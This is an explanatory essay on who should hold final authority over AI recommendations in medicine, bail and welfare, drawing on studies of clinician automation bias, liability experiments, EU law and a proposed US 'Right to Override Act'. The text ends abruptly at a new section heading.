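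According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings to set the colour of a signal light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100 per cent, and green only if all three ratings are 100 per cent. Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

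That is about half the fall in the first trial, though the two figures come from different groups of physicians and different versions of ChatGPT. The overall score combines flawed and sound cases, so it doesn't measure how much of the gain came from catching errors. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the three models to spot. They would probably have more trouble with mistakes that language models make naturally, since one of the three, GPT-5.1, was checking advice from a model in its own family. If the hospital's software makes an error that its warning light also misses, the light will be green even though the advice is wrong.

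The format of the advice can also matter. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment with 101 American radiologists in which step-by-step explanations improved diagnoses the most, while lists of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. A physician can check a step in an explanation against the scan, but a list may make the wrong answer look as though it has already been weighed against the alternatives.

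### Physicians who saw the results and kept believing the label

Participants in these trials did not learn how the patients fared. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), they did. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

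In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 per cent of treated patients and 20 per cent of untreated patients recovered, so the drug's true effect was 50 percentage points. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without the drug.

| | "High sensitivity" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
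| First experiment: physicians' rating of the drug (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 51 | 50 for both |
| Second experiment: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Second experiment: physicians' rating of the drug (0 to 100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The first result is less damning than it looks because the average physician treated only about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With so few patients, recovery rates in two groups that respond equally well will differ by at least 15 percentage points about three times in ten. A physician who initially trusted the label could reasonably keep believing in a modest difference.

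The second result is harder to excuse. The average physician gave the drug to 34 or 35 patients and withheld it from about 25, and about 70 per cent of each group recovered. If the drug had raised the recovery rate by even 47 percentage points, fewer than a quarter of the untreated patients would have recovered.

The label also affected what evidence the physicians collected. They treated most of the patients who were supposed to respond, saw most of them recover and credited the drug, but had few untreated patients with the same label for comparison. The invented hospital has the same problem. If staff treat everyone the software flags and most of them recover, each recovery looks like a sepsis case caught in time, and nobody finds out how many would have recovered without antibiotics.

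Vinas and colleagues concede that following the AI may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no other facts about the patients and might have assumed that somebody had validated the system, as they usually can with the classifications they use at work. This is a fair defence of their treatment decisions but a weaker one of their ratings, which they gave after seeing all 60 outcomes. In the first experiment, neither a physician's general attitude to AI nor her opinion of this system's reliability had a significant effect on how often she gave the drug, so a hospital probably can't solve the problem by choosing sceptics as reviewers.

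### The errors that reviewers catch

People catch some kinds of AI error more often than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department where a language model drafted the discharge summaries for families and their doctors. Physicians removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but caught only six of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. A physician who has just examined a child will notice if the draft lists an allergy that nobody mentioned. She is less likely to notice that "MS" was written out as "multiple sclerosis" when the note meant "mitral stenosis", because the words look like something a doctor would write.

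None of the discrepancies in the final medical records was seriously consequential, but the trial is still a reason not to judge reviewers by how much they edit. Physicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, which a manager might take for vigilance, yet they left nearly three-quarters of the wrong expansions uncorrected. Higher stakes don't necessarily make people more attentive either. Ashoo reports a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians spotted only 15.8 per cent of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, and did no better when the potential consequences were more serious.

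Experience can help people notice when an AI is wrong, but experienced people still miss many errors. Sánchez describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build up trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from about 82 to 45 per cent among very experienced readers.

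The effect of wrong advice can be much smaller. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. The advice made them more accurate overall, and wrong advice overturned correct estimates at a rate of about 7 per cent. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the advice less. A hospital that relies on its experts to resist bad advice should therefore avoid hurrying them.

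### Who is better placed to notice

These results weaken the claim that physicians should have the final say simply because they are experts. If a hospital gives physicians the final say so that they can catch the software's mistakes, it needs evidence that they do, for this system and this kind of mistake. The results have little effect on the argument that physicians should choose which risks to take, because that argument doesn't depend on their finding errors in the system's estimates.

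End users have a better claim to the final say when they can check the system's output against other information, as the hotline workers in Allegheny County could. The listeners in the heart-sound trial had only the recording. But the nurse who knows about the steroid tablets can still defer to the system, like the participants who gave up correct first answers. The hospital therefore also has to make clear that it expects her to act on what she knows.

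The human failures are a reason to give designers and deployers the final say only if they would detect the same faults sooner. Schlicker and colleagues think designers and deployers may be better placed to do so because they can monitor results across many patients, but the trial did not test this. There is a strong statistical reason to expect it. Suppose a fault raises the share of sepsis cases that the software misses from 10 to 30 per cent. Among 30 patients with sepsis, seven or more misses would occur about 84 per cent of the time with the fault and less than 3 per cent of the time without it, so a count of seven is a good alarm. A nurse who looks after one such patient a fortnight needs more than a year to see 30. A hospital that treats five a week needs six weeks, and a company that receives the outcomes from 200 similar hospitals needs less than a day.

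The company loses its advantage if only one of the 200 hospitals has the fault. The overall miss rate then rises from 10 to 10.1 per cent, which nobody looking at the total will notice, and the hospital is in the best position to find the fault. All of these figures also depend on someone recording which patients turned out to have sepsis, and a patient whom the software missed may not be diagnosed until days later, or at another hospital.

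Sometimes the people using an AI system notice its errors first, and sometimes only a wider check reveals them. At the University of Pennsylvania's health system, a routine check exposed a problem in an algorithm that predicts cancer patients' chances of dying, according to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*. Doctors there use the predictions as prompts to discuss end-of-life care, and a single doctor would have struggled to see from her own patients that they were off. In Allegheny County, however, the hotline workers were compensating for wrong scores before the county discovered the fault that caused them. Waymo recalled its cars only after Texas officials had counted the cars' illegal passes of school buses. Designers and deployers can notice more than the person on the spot, but only if they look for errors, and they may have commercial reasons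 not to look very hard.

A hospital can also pool its physicians' judgements to detect faults that no single physician notices. Twenty-four people in the heart-sound trial recorded an answer before they saw the advice. If each was right 80 per cent of the time, their first answers would have disagreed with the system about 62 times in the first 240 judgements and about 106 times in the next 240. Someone comparing those totals halfway through the session would have had good reason to suspect a fault before the system was performing at its worst.

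## Who is responsible, and what the law requires

When a fault goes unnoticed and harms a patient, a court or an employer has to decide who is responsible. Many people think that person should also have the final say, because whoever is responsible for a decision should control it. If a family can sue the physician over a missed case of sepsis, it seems unfair to make her follow software she believes is wrong. Giving her control also has a practical justification, because someone who will be held responsible for a mistake has a reason to prevent it, provided she has the power to.

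But this argument takes the physician's liability as given, and the law can shift liability to someone else. A hospital could make every warning binding and agree to pay all resulting claims. The physician would lose the power to decide, but she would no longer be liable, so she could not complain that the arrangement was unfair. Her liability is therefore a reason to give authority and responsibility to the same party, but that party need not be the physician.

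The converse principle, that whoever controls a decision should answer for it, works better when control is shared. Suppose the man with mottled skin dies of sepsis. The company set a threshold that his score did not reach, the hospital gave each nurse twelve patients, and the nurse saw his mottled knees but deferred to the software. Each of them could have prevented the death, so each should answer for their own choice. A court may struggle to divide responsibility into percentages, but that does not justify placing all of it on the nurse.

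### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with limited control over an automated system can be wrongly blamed when it fails. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technology by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down as designed and backup pumps started, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The operators had no direct reading of how much water was left, and they inferred from misleading instruments that there was too much. They overrode the automatic safety system and shut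 off the remaining pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

This was a bad override. A journalist later said the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left it alone, which is a fair argument for locking some safety systems. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that the headline left out the designers of the control room, the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe, and the cost-cutting in how workers tested the valves. The operators' decision made sense given what their instruments showed.

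Her account is harder to apply to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. US investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. She failed at her only task. But Uber had designed that task, and people are bad at watching a machine for hours in case they need to take over for a few seconds.

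The idea of a crumple zone does not settle how much blame an operator deserves. One reasonable test is whether competent people in the same position would usually have done better. Most participants in the heart-sound trial missed the system's decline, so disciplining one of them for missing it would punish an ordinary limit of human attention. Discipline would be easier to justify if all the others had noticed.

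Experiments give mixed support to the idea that people tend to blame the nearest human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that when two team members share responsibility for an error, people hold the human more responsible if the other member is an AI system than if it is another person, even when they are that human themselves. But *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) cites one study that found less blame for the automated member of a driving team when both members erred, and another that found more blame for automated drivers. In medicine, this tendency looks fairly consistent. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

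*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives an example similar to the invented hospital. A chatbot recommends a drug that the patient should not take, and the blame falls on the nurse whose job is now to be the human in the loop. An employer can create such a post cheaply by giving the nurse the authority to reject any recommendation and sending her several hundred a shift. The employer can then blame her when one of them does harm.

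### Blame and bail in Kentucky

People may decide differently when they expect to be blamed. The best evidence comes from Kentucky, where the state changed what it recommended to judges without changing its risk algorithm. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) covers about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. A checklist gave each defendant up to 24 points for things like a pending case or an earlier failure to appear in court. Officials told judges over the phone whether the total made the defendant a low, moderate or high risk.

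In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". About 90 per cent of cases fell into the low- and moderate-risk groups, but judges had been granting release without money in only 32 per cent of all cases. The legislature had therefore set a far more lenient standard than judges had been using.

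Judges could already learn the risk level, but lenient decisions still rose by about 50 per cent among low- and moderate-risk defendants, which suggests that the recommendation did more than pass on information. To isolate its effect, Albright compared defendants just below the 14-point line for high risk, who got the recommendation, with those just above it, who did not, before and after the law. For these marginal cases, the rise was around 40 per cent.

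Part of that rise came from the law also requiring judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges had already been using it in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for this, she attributes a rise of 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases to the recommendation itself. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points among people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, even though judges could tell without an algorithm that these defendants were low-risk.

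Her explanation is that judges expected less blame for a mistake if they had followed the recommendation. People can see when a release goes wrong, but not when a detention was needless. Suppose that money bail keeps half of defendants in jail, that a judge counts each detention as a loss of 1, and that she expects criticism equal to a loss of 5 if a release goes wrong. Requiring money gives the judge an average loss of 0.5, so she will release a defendant without it only if his risk is below 10 per cent. If the recommendation lets her share the blame and halves the criticism to 2.5, she will release anyone below 20 per cent. A defendant at 15 per cent now goes home, although her estimate of his risk has not changed. The extra loss from departing from a default appears here as a smaller loss from following it.

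Albright says in *Who decides* (McKay 2025) that some of the blame for a lenient choice may now go to the legislature. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that decisions changed, because nobody measured what the judges feared. She infers the shift in blame from a model in which damage to reputation is the only penalty, and from anecdotes such as New York judges saying in court that the law had forced them to release people. Some Kentucky judges may instead have thought that an elected legislature was entitled to tell them how lenient to be, or have found it easier not to give a reason. But Angelova and colleagues found that judges follow recommendations to detain more often just before an election, which also suggests that criticism matters to them.

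The Kentucky legislature wanted different decisions from judges and got many of them while leaving judges the final say. A hospital can influence its nurses' decisions in the same way without meaning to. If it investigates every nurse who dismisses a correct warning but none who obeys a false one, it discourages overrides as effectively as a rule against them would.

### How jurors and medical experts judge an override

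Some evidence supports physicians' fear of being sued for departing from an AI system's advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians each read one version of an invented case. In the case, a woman with ovarian cancer suffers harm after chemotherapy. Her hospital's AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and her physician had either followed the advice or given the other dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. In the United States, juries of laypeople judge such cases, while German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

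| Dose the patient received | What the physician did with the AI's advice | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed it | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Overrode it | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Followed it | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Overrode it | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In a study by Tacconelli and colleagues, all three groups thought it more reasonable to follow the AI's advice than to reject it when it recommended the standard dose. When it recommended an unusual dose, the ratings for following and rejecting the advice were about equal. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not deter physicians from using AI.

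That comparison mixes the effect of overriding the AI with the effect of departing from standard care, since a physician who rejects advice to give the standard dose does both. Comparing patients who received the same dose separates the two effects. American adults marked the physician down by 0.42 points for overriding the AI, whichever dose she gave. German physicians marked her down by 0.76 points when she gave the unusual dose against the AI's advice. The German physicians' difference for the standard dose, and the German adults' small difference for the unusual dose, could be chance. So overriding the AI carries its own penalty, at least with American jurors. The first comparison hides this penalty when the AI gives unusual advice, because the physician's credit for standard care offsets it.

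The penalty is modest. Every average was above the midpoint of the scale, and individual ratings varied by far more than 0.42 points. The study used a single written case, assumed that the treatment had caused the harm, and recruited its physicians from four university hospitals, who may differ from the experts courts appoint.

A physician's liability in practice also depends on how often her patients are harmed, which the study held fixed. Suppose that when she follows the advice, 4 patients in 100 are harmed and courts find against her in half of those cases. She then faces two adverse judgments per 100 patients. If well-founded overrides cut the harm to 2 in 100 and courts find against her in 70 per cent of those cases, she faces 1.4. Good overrides can therefore reduce her liability even if jurors judge them more harshly.

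Mock jurors have been harsher towards radiologists. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants. According to Bettelheim, when the AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9 per cent of participants sided with the patient over a missed brain bleed and 78.7 per cent over a missed lung cancer. Fewer sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the problem, or when they learned the AI's error rate.

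In both cases the radiologist dismissed a correct flag. Nobody in the experiment judged a radiologist who accepted a false flag and sent a healthy person for a biopsy, and such patients seldom sue. The legal pressure on a radiologist who doubts a flag is therefore mostly to order the extra scan. Telling jurors the system's error rate is a sensible correction, because if most of its flags are false, a careful radiologist has to dismiss most of them and will dismiss a few real ones.

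The order of work also matters to jurors. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a study in which 282 people read about the missed brain bleed. Nearly 75 per cent thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag. In the heart-sound trial, there was no sign that judging first protected patients from a failing system. A hospital might therefore adopt double reading because it looks careful in court, but see little improvement in its diagnoses.

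Fear of liability may fade with use. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an NHS evaluation of chest X-ray software, found that radiologists were at first slightly wary of disagreeing with the software but soon became comfortable overriding it. They pointed out that they had the patient's history and earlier images, which the software lacked. Few court judgments exist to show whether the fear is justified. Sánchez cites a September 2026 report that the body handling negligence claims for the NHS in England had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

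### Contracts that hand over the final say

Avoiding liability can be a reason for companies to give physicians the final say. In *Sampson v. HeartWise*, which the Alabama Supreme Court decided in 2023, a family sued over a death after a clinic had used heart-screening software. The opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, describes the software as a program that turns test results into a report and leaves the clinic's staff full discretion over treatment. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* cites the case as a reason for companies to state that their tools only assist medical judgement.

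Such a clause is fair if the physician can check the output. If she can't, it shifts the cost of the company's mistakes to her without giving her anything she can use.

In November 2026, according to Bettelheim, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended. Vendors would be liable for such errors, as would hospitals or insurers that require staff to use a particular product. Three months earlier, the association had argued that physicians should stay responsible for balancing risks and making decisions. The two positions are compatible only if the protection is narrow. It should cover a physician who could not have known that the software had used an out-of-date diagnosis, because she had no control over that error, but not one who accepted a recommendation she could see was wrong.

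This kind of protection could also discourage overrides. If the law protects a physician when she follows a tool but not when she overrides it, following it becomes the safer choice in doubtful cases, as it may have for the judges in Kentucky. To avoid this, the law would need to treat a well-documented override as a proper use of the tool.

An EU product liability directive, which member countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person who proves that the software was defective and caused the harm doesn't have to prove that its maker was careless. The maker can't exclude this liability by contract, and a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what the maker owes the injured person. A clause like the one in Alabama would therefore not protect the maker of defective software from a patient's claim, even if a physician had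 failed to catch the defect.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's main duties concern high-risk systems, which include many used in medicine, recruitment, credit and justice. Article 14 requires providers, roughly the system designers, to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, stop the system, decide not to use it in any particular situation, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

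Article 26 applies to deployers, such as hospitals and banks. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The two articles depend on each other, since a nurse can override a system only if it has an override button and her manager allows her to press it.

These duties do not apply yet. They were to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but an amendment adopted that year moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI that is part of a regulated product, such as many medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

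Even then, the Act will not settle who has the final say at the invented hospital. It requires that someone with authority be able to override the software, but Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. The hospital could give that authority to the nurse, the physician or a clinician in a control room, and the Act does not rank them if they disagree. It also does not define a justified override. The patient may be able to demand an explanation under Article 86, which covers certain decisions based on high-risk systems, but that right gives her no power over the decision.

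A partial exception applies when a system identifies someone remotely by face or another bodily feature. The deployer generally may not act on the match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so one person's doubt can be enough to block action. This rule suits decisions where a false match could get an innocent person arrested, but a hospital that applied it to sepsis would delay treatment whenever one of two colleagues hesitated.

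Competent people also need information that the deployer may not have. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines software that ranks job applicants with a language model from another company. The recruiter makes the final choice. But the firm that built the ranking software may be unable to learn enough about the model to document how it behaves, so it cannot give the employer that information. A recruiter who doubts that an applicant belongs in tenth place may have full authority to move her up but very little information on which to base that decision.

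### When the score is already the decision

The AI Act is written for cases where a person decides and the system assists. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's older data protection law, covers decisions based solely on automated processing. People have the right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law permits or that the person has explicitly agreed to. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

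A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software produces. The EU's Court of Justice limited a version of this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores people's creditworthiness. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency outlined its scoring method but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

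The Court held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise nobody would have to explain a loan refusal properly, because the lender that made the decision didn't know how the score was produced, and SCHUFA, which did know, hadn't formally made a decision.

On this reasoning, the legal status of a score depends partly on how people use it. A score is evidence if loan officers regularly depart from it because of what applicants tell them, but it is close to being the decision if they approve every refusal it indicates. The Court did not specify a percentage of overrides, and a low rate is ambiguous because officers may have little reason to depart from an excellent score. A bank that wants to show that its staff really decide would therefore do better to provide the officers' reasons than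 their override rate.

### Authority that exists only on paper

Other oversight arrangements have failed because the people overseeing the system could not use the authority they were supposed to have. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (September 2025) lists common false assumptions about oversight, including that operators have the authority to decide and that they have workable means to override the system.

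In 2020, the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades, and about 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Even people with formal authority might not use it, because they expect trouble if the system turns out to have been right.

In the second example, Poland used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers at job centres could change a person's group, but they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. The screen also made it hard to judge whether a result fitted the person. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. An Australian scheme for recovering welfare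 debts went wrong in a related way. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but management set targets for how many they issued.

The European Union's TechDispatch recommends that where operators rely heavily on a system's suggestions, the organisation should treat the system as if it were acting alone and add safeguards to match. If nurses at the invented hospital accept nearly every warning, the hospital should test the software as strictly as if no nurse were there. The document offers no legal interpretation, so it is not binding. It also suggests that managers ask what happened to the last person who overruled the system, a simple check that Article 26 will soon make more pressing.

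### A right to override in American health care

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Right to Override Act* (2025), aims to protect health workers who overrule AI systems. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced it as S. 2997 on 9 October 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health committee. It is not law, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Markey's office says in *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation Requiring Human Oversight of Health Care Decisions* (2025) that health workers often cannot override AI systems or face punishment for doing so. Three unions, including the largest American nurses' union, endorsed the bill. They have an interest in protecting their members' jobs as well as patients.

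The bill defines an override as "making a decision contrary to such output". Employers would have to allow a timely override whenever a health professional, acting within the tasks that her licence and state law permit, judges it appropriate for the patient. Her own judgement at the time would be enough. She would not have to show that she had information the software lacked, or write down a reason, so the bill would protect an override made by reflex by a tired physician as well as one based on a nurse's discovery about steroid tablets.

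It covers nurses, home health aides and physicians, as well as the clinicians who decide for insurers whether to pay for treatment, as in the Medicare pilot. But it gives none of them priority over the others. If the nurse wants to dismiss the sepsis warning and the physician wants to act on it, both are exercising protected judgement. The scope-of-practice test would settle some of these conflicts, since a nurse generally can't prescribe antibiotics, but not all of them. The oncology nurse in Sacramento who needed a physician's approval to depart from the sepsis protocol could argue that recognising a misleading alert is part of nursing, and the hospital could reply that withholding the treatment is outside a nurse's scope of practice.

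Employers would have to train staff in how the system works, where it may be biased, and when and how to override it. Each employer would also need a committee to review its policies every quarter, with at least as many ordinary staff as managers and a seat for any union. Employers could not dismiss, demote or give a poor review to anyone for overriding an output in line with the bill. Staff could sue, and the Department of Labor could impose penalties of up to $76,987 for a violation and ten times that for repeat violations.

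The bill would protect her from her manager, but it states that it gives no defence against a malpractice claim over an override. The American Medical Association's proposal does deal with lawsuits. Nurses are more likely to worry about their jobs and physicians about lawsuits, which may explain why their organisations have asked for different things.

The bill's most difficult provision would require employers to prohibit the sharing of data on how often a named professional, or an identifiable group, follows or departs from the system. The purpose is sound. A nurse who knows that her manager receives a monthly count of how often she disagrees with the system has a reason to accept warnings she thinks are wrong, and the hospital would lose the overrides it most needs.

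But a hospital also needs to know whose overrides help patients. Suppose two nurses each override 100 outputs, and overriding a correct output does as much harm as accepting a wrong one. The first nurse is right 80 times, so she prevents 60 more errors than she causes. The second is right 30 times, so she causes 40 more than she prevents. Their combined record, right in 55 per cent of cases, makes overriding look mildly useful and hides the difference between them. Someone who saw the separate records could help the second nurse, or find out what the first one was noticing.

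The bill would still let hospitals review how the AI system performs, and pooled figures could show which reasons for overriding it tend to be good. But the bill does not define "sharing", so a hospital's lawyers would have to guess whether a quality team may see individual records the software has already stored. The ban also has an exception for malpractice or negligence proceedings, so a nurse's record could reach the lawyer of a patient she had harmed, even though colleagues who might have used it to prevent the harm were never allowed to see it.

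## Ways of dividing the final say

The law lets a hospital choose whose judgement prevails, and the choice can vary from case to case. The nurse, the physician, the software company and the patient each know something that the others don't. Giving one of them all the authority wastes what the others know and leaves nobody to catch that party's mistakes. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight among people who check individual outputs as they appear, people who look for patterns across many cases, and people who enforce the rules.

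Sharing authority can also leave nobody in charge. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring and found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the work to the other. An arrangement therefore has to specify who decides when the person and the AI disagree, and what event passes the decision to someone else.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What triggers it | Main cost | Where it fails |
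|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | The physician in charge, after hearing a colleague | Physician and AI reach different diagnoses | Delay and the colleague's time | Physician and AI make the same mistake |
| Escalation | A supervisor | A high-risk case or a wish to override | Delay and the supervisor's time | The supervisor knows too little about the case |
| Capped overrides | The user up to a limit, then the AI | The user reaches the limit | Good overrides that the limit blocks | Many cases need an override at once |
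| One-way overrides | The user in one direction, the AI in the other | The direction of the change | Good overrides in the blocked direction | The permitted direction is the dangerous one |
| Routing | The AI in routine cases, a person in the rest | The AI's uncertainty or the type of case | Building and checking the selection | The AI is confident and wrong |

### A second opinion when physician and AI disagree

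Some health systems already require second opinions. In German breast cancer screening, a second doctor automatically checks the first doctor's diagnosis. Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, consider whether an AI system could replace the second doctor. They conclude that it can do so only when it agrees with the doctor in charge. If its diagnosis contradicts hers, she must ask another doctor, a requirement they call the rule of disagreement.

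Their argument starts with two physicians who disagree. Each can give reasons, and the physician in charge either changes her mind or explains why she hasn't. They argue that an AI system finds correlations but cannot offer or respond to reasons, so she can't justify the diagnosis if she follows it or say where it went wrong if she rejects it. They compare the system to a colleague with an excellent record who sends a contrary diagnosis and dies before anyone can question him. In their view, she should not simply adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer take responsibility for it. They would still treat his note as good evidence, and they treat the AI's output the same way.

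A simple calculation shows how much the rule can help. It assumes there are two possible diagnoses, each physician is right 80 per cent of the time, everyone's errors are unrelated, and the second physician's view is final.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Cases in 100 that need a second physician | Accuracy under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32 | 89.6% |
| 90% | 26 | 92.8% |
| 95% | 23 | 94.4% |
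| 99% | 21 | 95.7% |

The rule beats the AI alone until the AI's accuracy reaches about 94 per cent. Above that, the second physician introduces more errors than she corrects. Two physicians who discuss their reasons might do better, since one may know something the other has missed. The effect on workload depends on what the hospital did before. With a 90 per cent accurate system, a clinic that used to have two doctors read every scan saves 74 second readings per 100 scans, while a clinic that used one doctor must add 26.

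Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement between a physician and an AI system also needs justifying. The two may reach the same answer for different reasons or by coincidence, and the physician can't tell which. Jongsma and Sand argue that if disagreement calls for a second physician's opinion, so does agreement, and diagnosis would then take longer than it did before AI.

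This objection goes too far if the errors are unrelated. If the AI is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the physician in 80, they agree in 74 cases and are wrong in only two of those. But the objection is serious if the physician and the AI tend to miss the same patients. In the worst case, the physician makes all ten of the AI's errors and ten more of her own. They then agree in 90 cases and are wrong in ten of those, and the rule calls in a colleague only for the ten cases in which the AI is right and the physician is wrong. A hospital could check for this problem by sending a random sample of agreements to a second physician, which would cost much less than sending them all.

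A physician can also agree with the machine just to save herself trouble. Kempt and colleagues, in their paper with Heilinger, expect some physicians to wait for the machine's diagnosis and adjust their own to avoid a conflict. A rule that makes her wake a colleague whenever she disagrees gives her another reason to do this. Kempt and Nagel recognise the risk and look to professional ethics to limit it. The hospital could instead have the software withhold its diagnosis until she has recorded hers, so that the hospital would know when the two had differed.

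Pozzi and colleagues argue that treatment for a clot in the lung works only if it is prompt, so waiting for a second physician could harm Dr Parker's patient. The second physician might also recommend a third treatment, such as a drug that dissolves clots, leaving Dr Parker with three proposals to choose from. They add that the second physician may have the same limits and biases as Dr Parker.

Kempt and Nagel give a partial answer. They accept that the rule gives up some of the AI's speed, and that where there are no doctors, the need for care outweighs their concern about responsibility. By the same reasoning, Dr Parker could act before her colleague arrives if waiting is more dangerous than either treatment. In their paper with Heilinger, the physician may break the tie alone if she gives adequate reasons, which removes both the delay and the independent check.

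The rule also needs a definition of contradiction. A contradiction is clear enough when one party diagnoses cancer and the other doesn't, but the sepsis software gives a probability. The hospital could count it as a contradiction when the physician's and the software's estimates fall on opposite sides of the treatment threshold.

### Asking a supervisor, or switching the system off

Escalation passes the decision to someone else, as the Allegheny County hotline did when a worker wanted to drop a high-risk call. A supervisor can compare the case with others and is less likely to be swayed by one upsetting conversation. But a supervisor who gives five minutes to each of 40 requests in a shift will spend more than three hours on them. The supervisor can also weigh only the facts that the user thinks to mention.

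Rules that require a supervisor's approval usually apply only when staff want to overrule the system, so agreeing with it is easier. An organisation could reduce this bias by also having supervisors check a random sample of the outputs that staff accept. It could also give supervisors a time limit for objecting to an override, after which the staff member's decision stands.

Authority can also depend on the scope of a decision. Gaube and colleagues apply their 2026 framework to air traffic control, where controllers decide for their own sectors of airspace and supervisors decide whether the system runs. A controller may have only seconds to reject a heading that would bring two aircraft too close together, so she can't wait for permission. A supervisor can more easily notice that controllers in three sectors have rejected similar advice within an hour, which suggests a fault in the system.

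If the supervisor switches the system off at a busy time, every controller loses its help at once. The supervisor will hesitate to do this unless there are enough controllers and they are in practice at working without the system. The division also fails if controllers work around bad advice without telling anyone. In the framework's radiology example, a clinical lead can take the less drastic step of suspending the AI only for the conditions it handles badly and reporting the problem to the vendor.

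### Two overrides per vending machine

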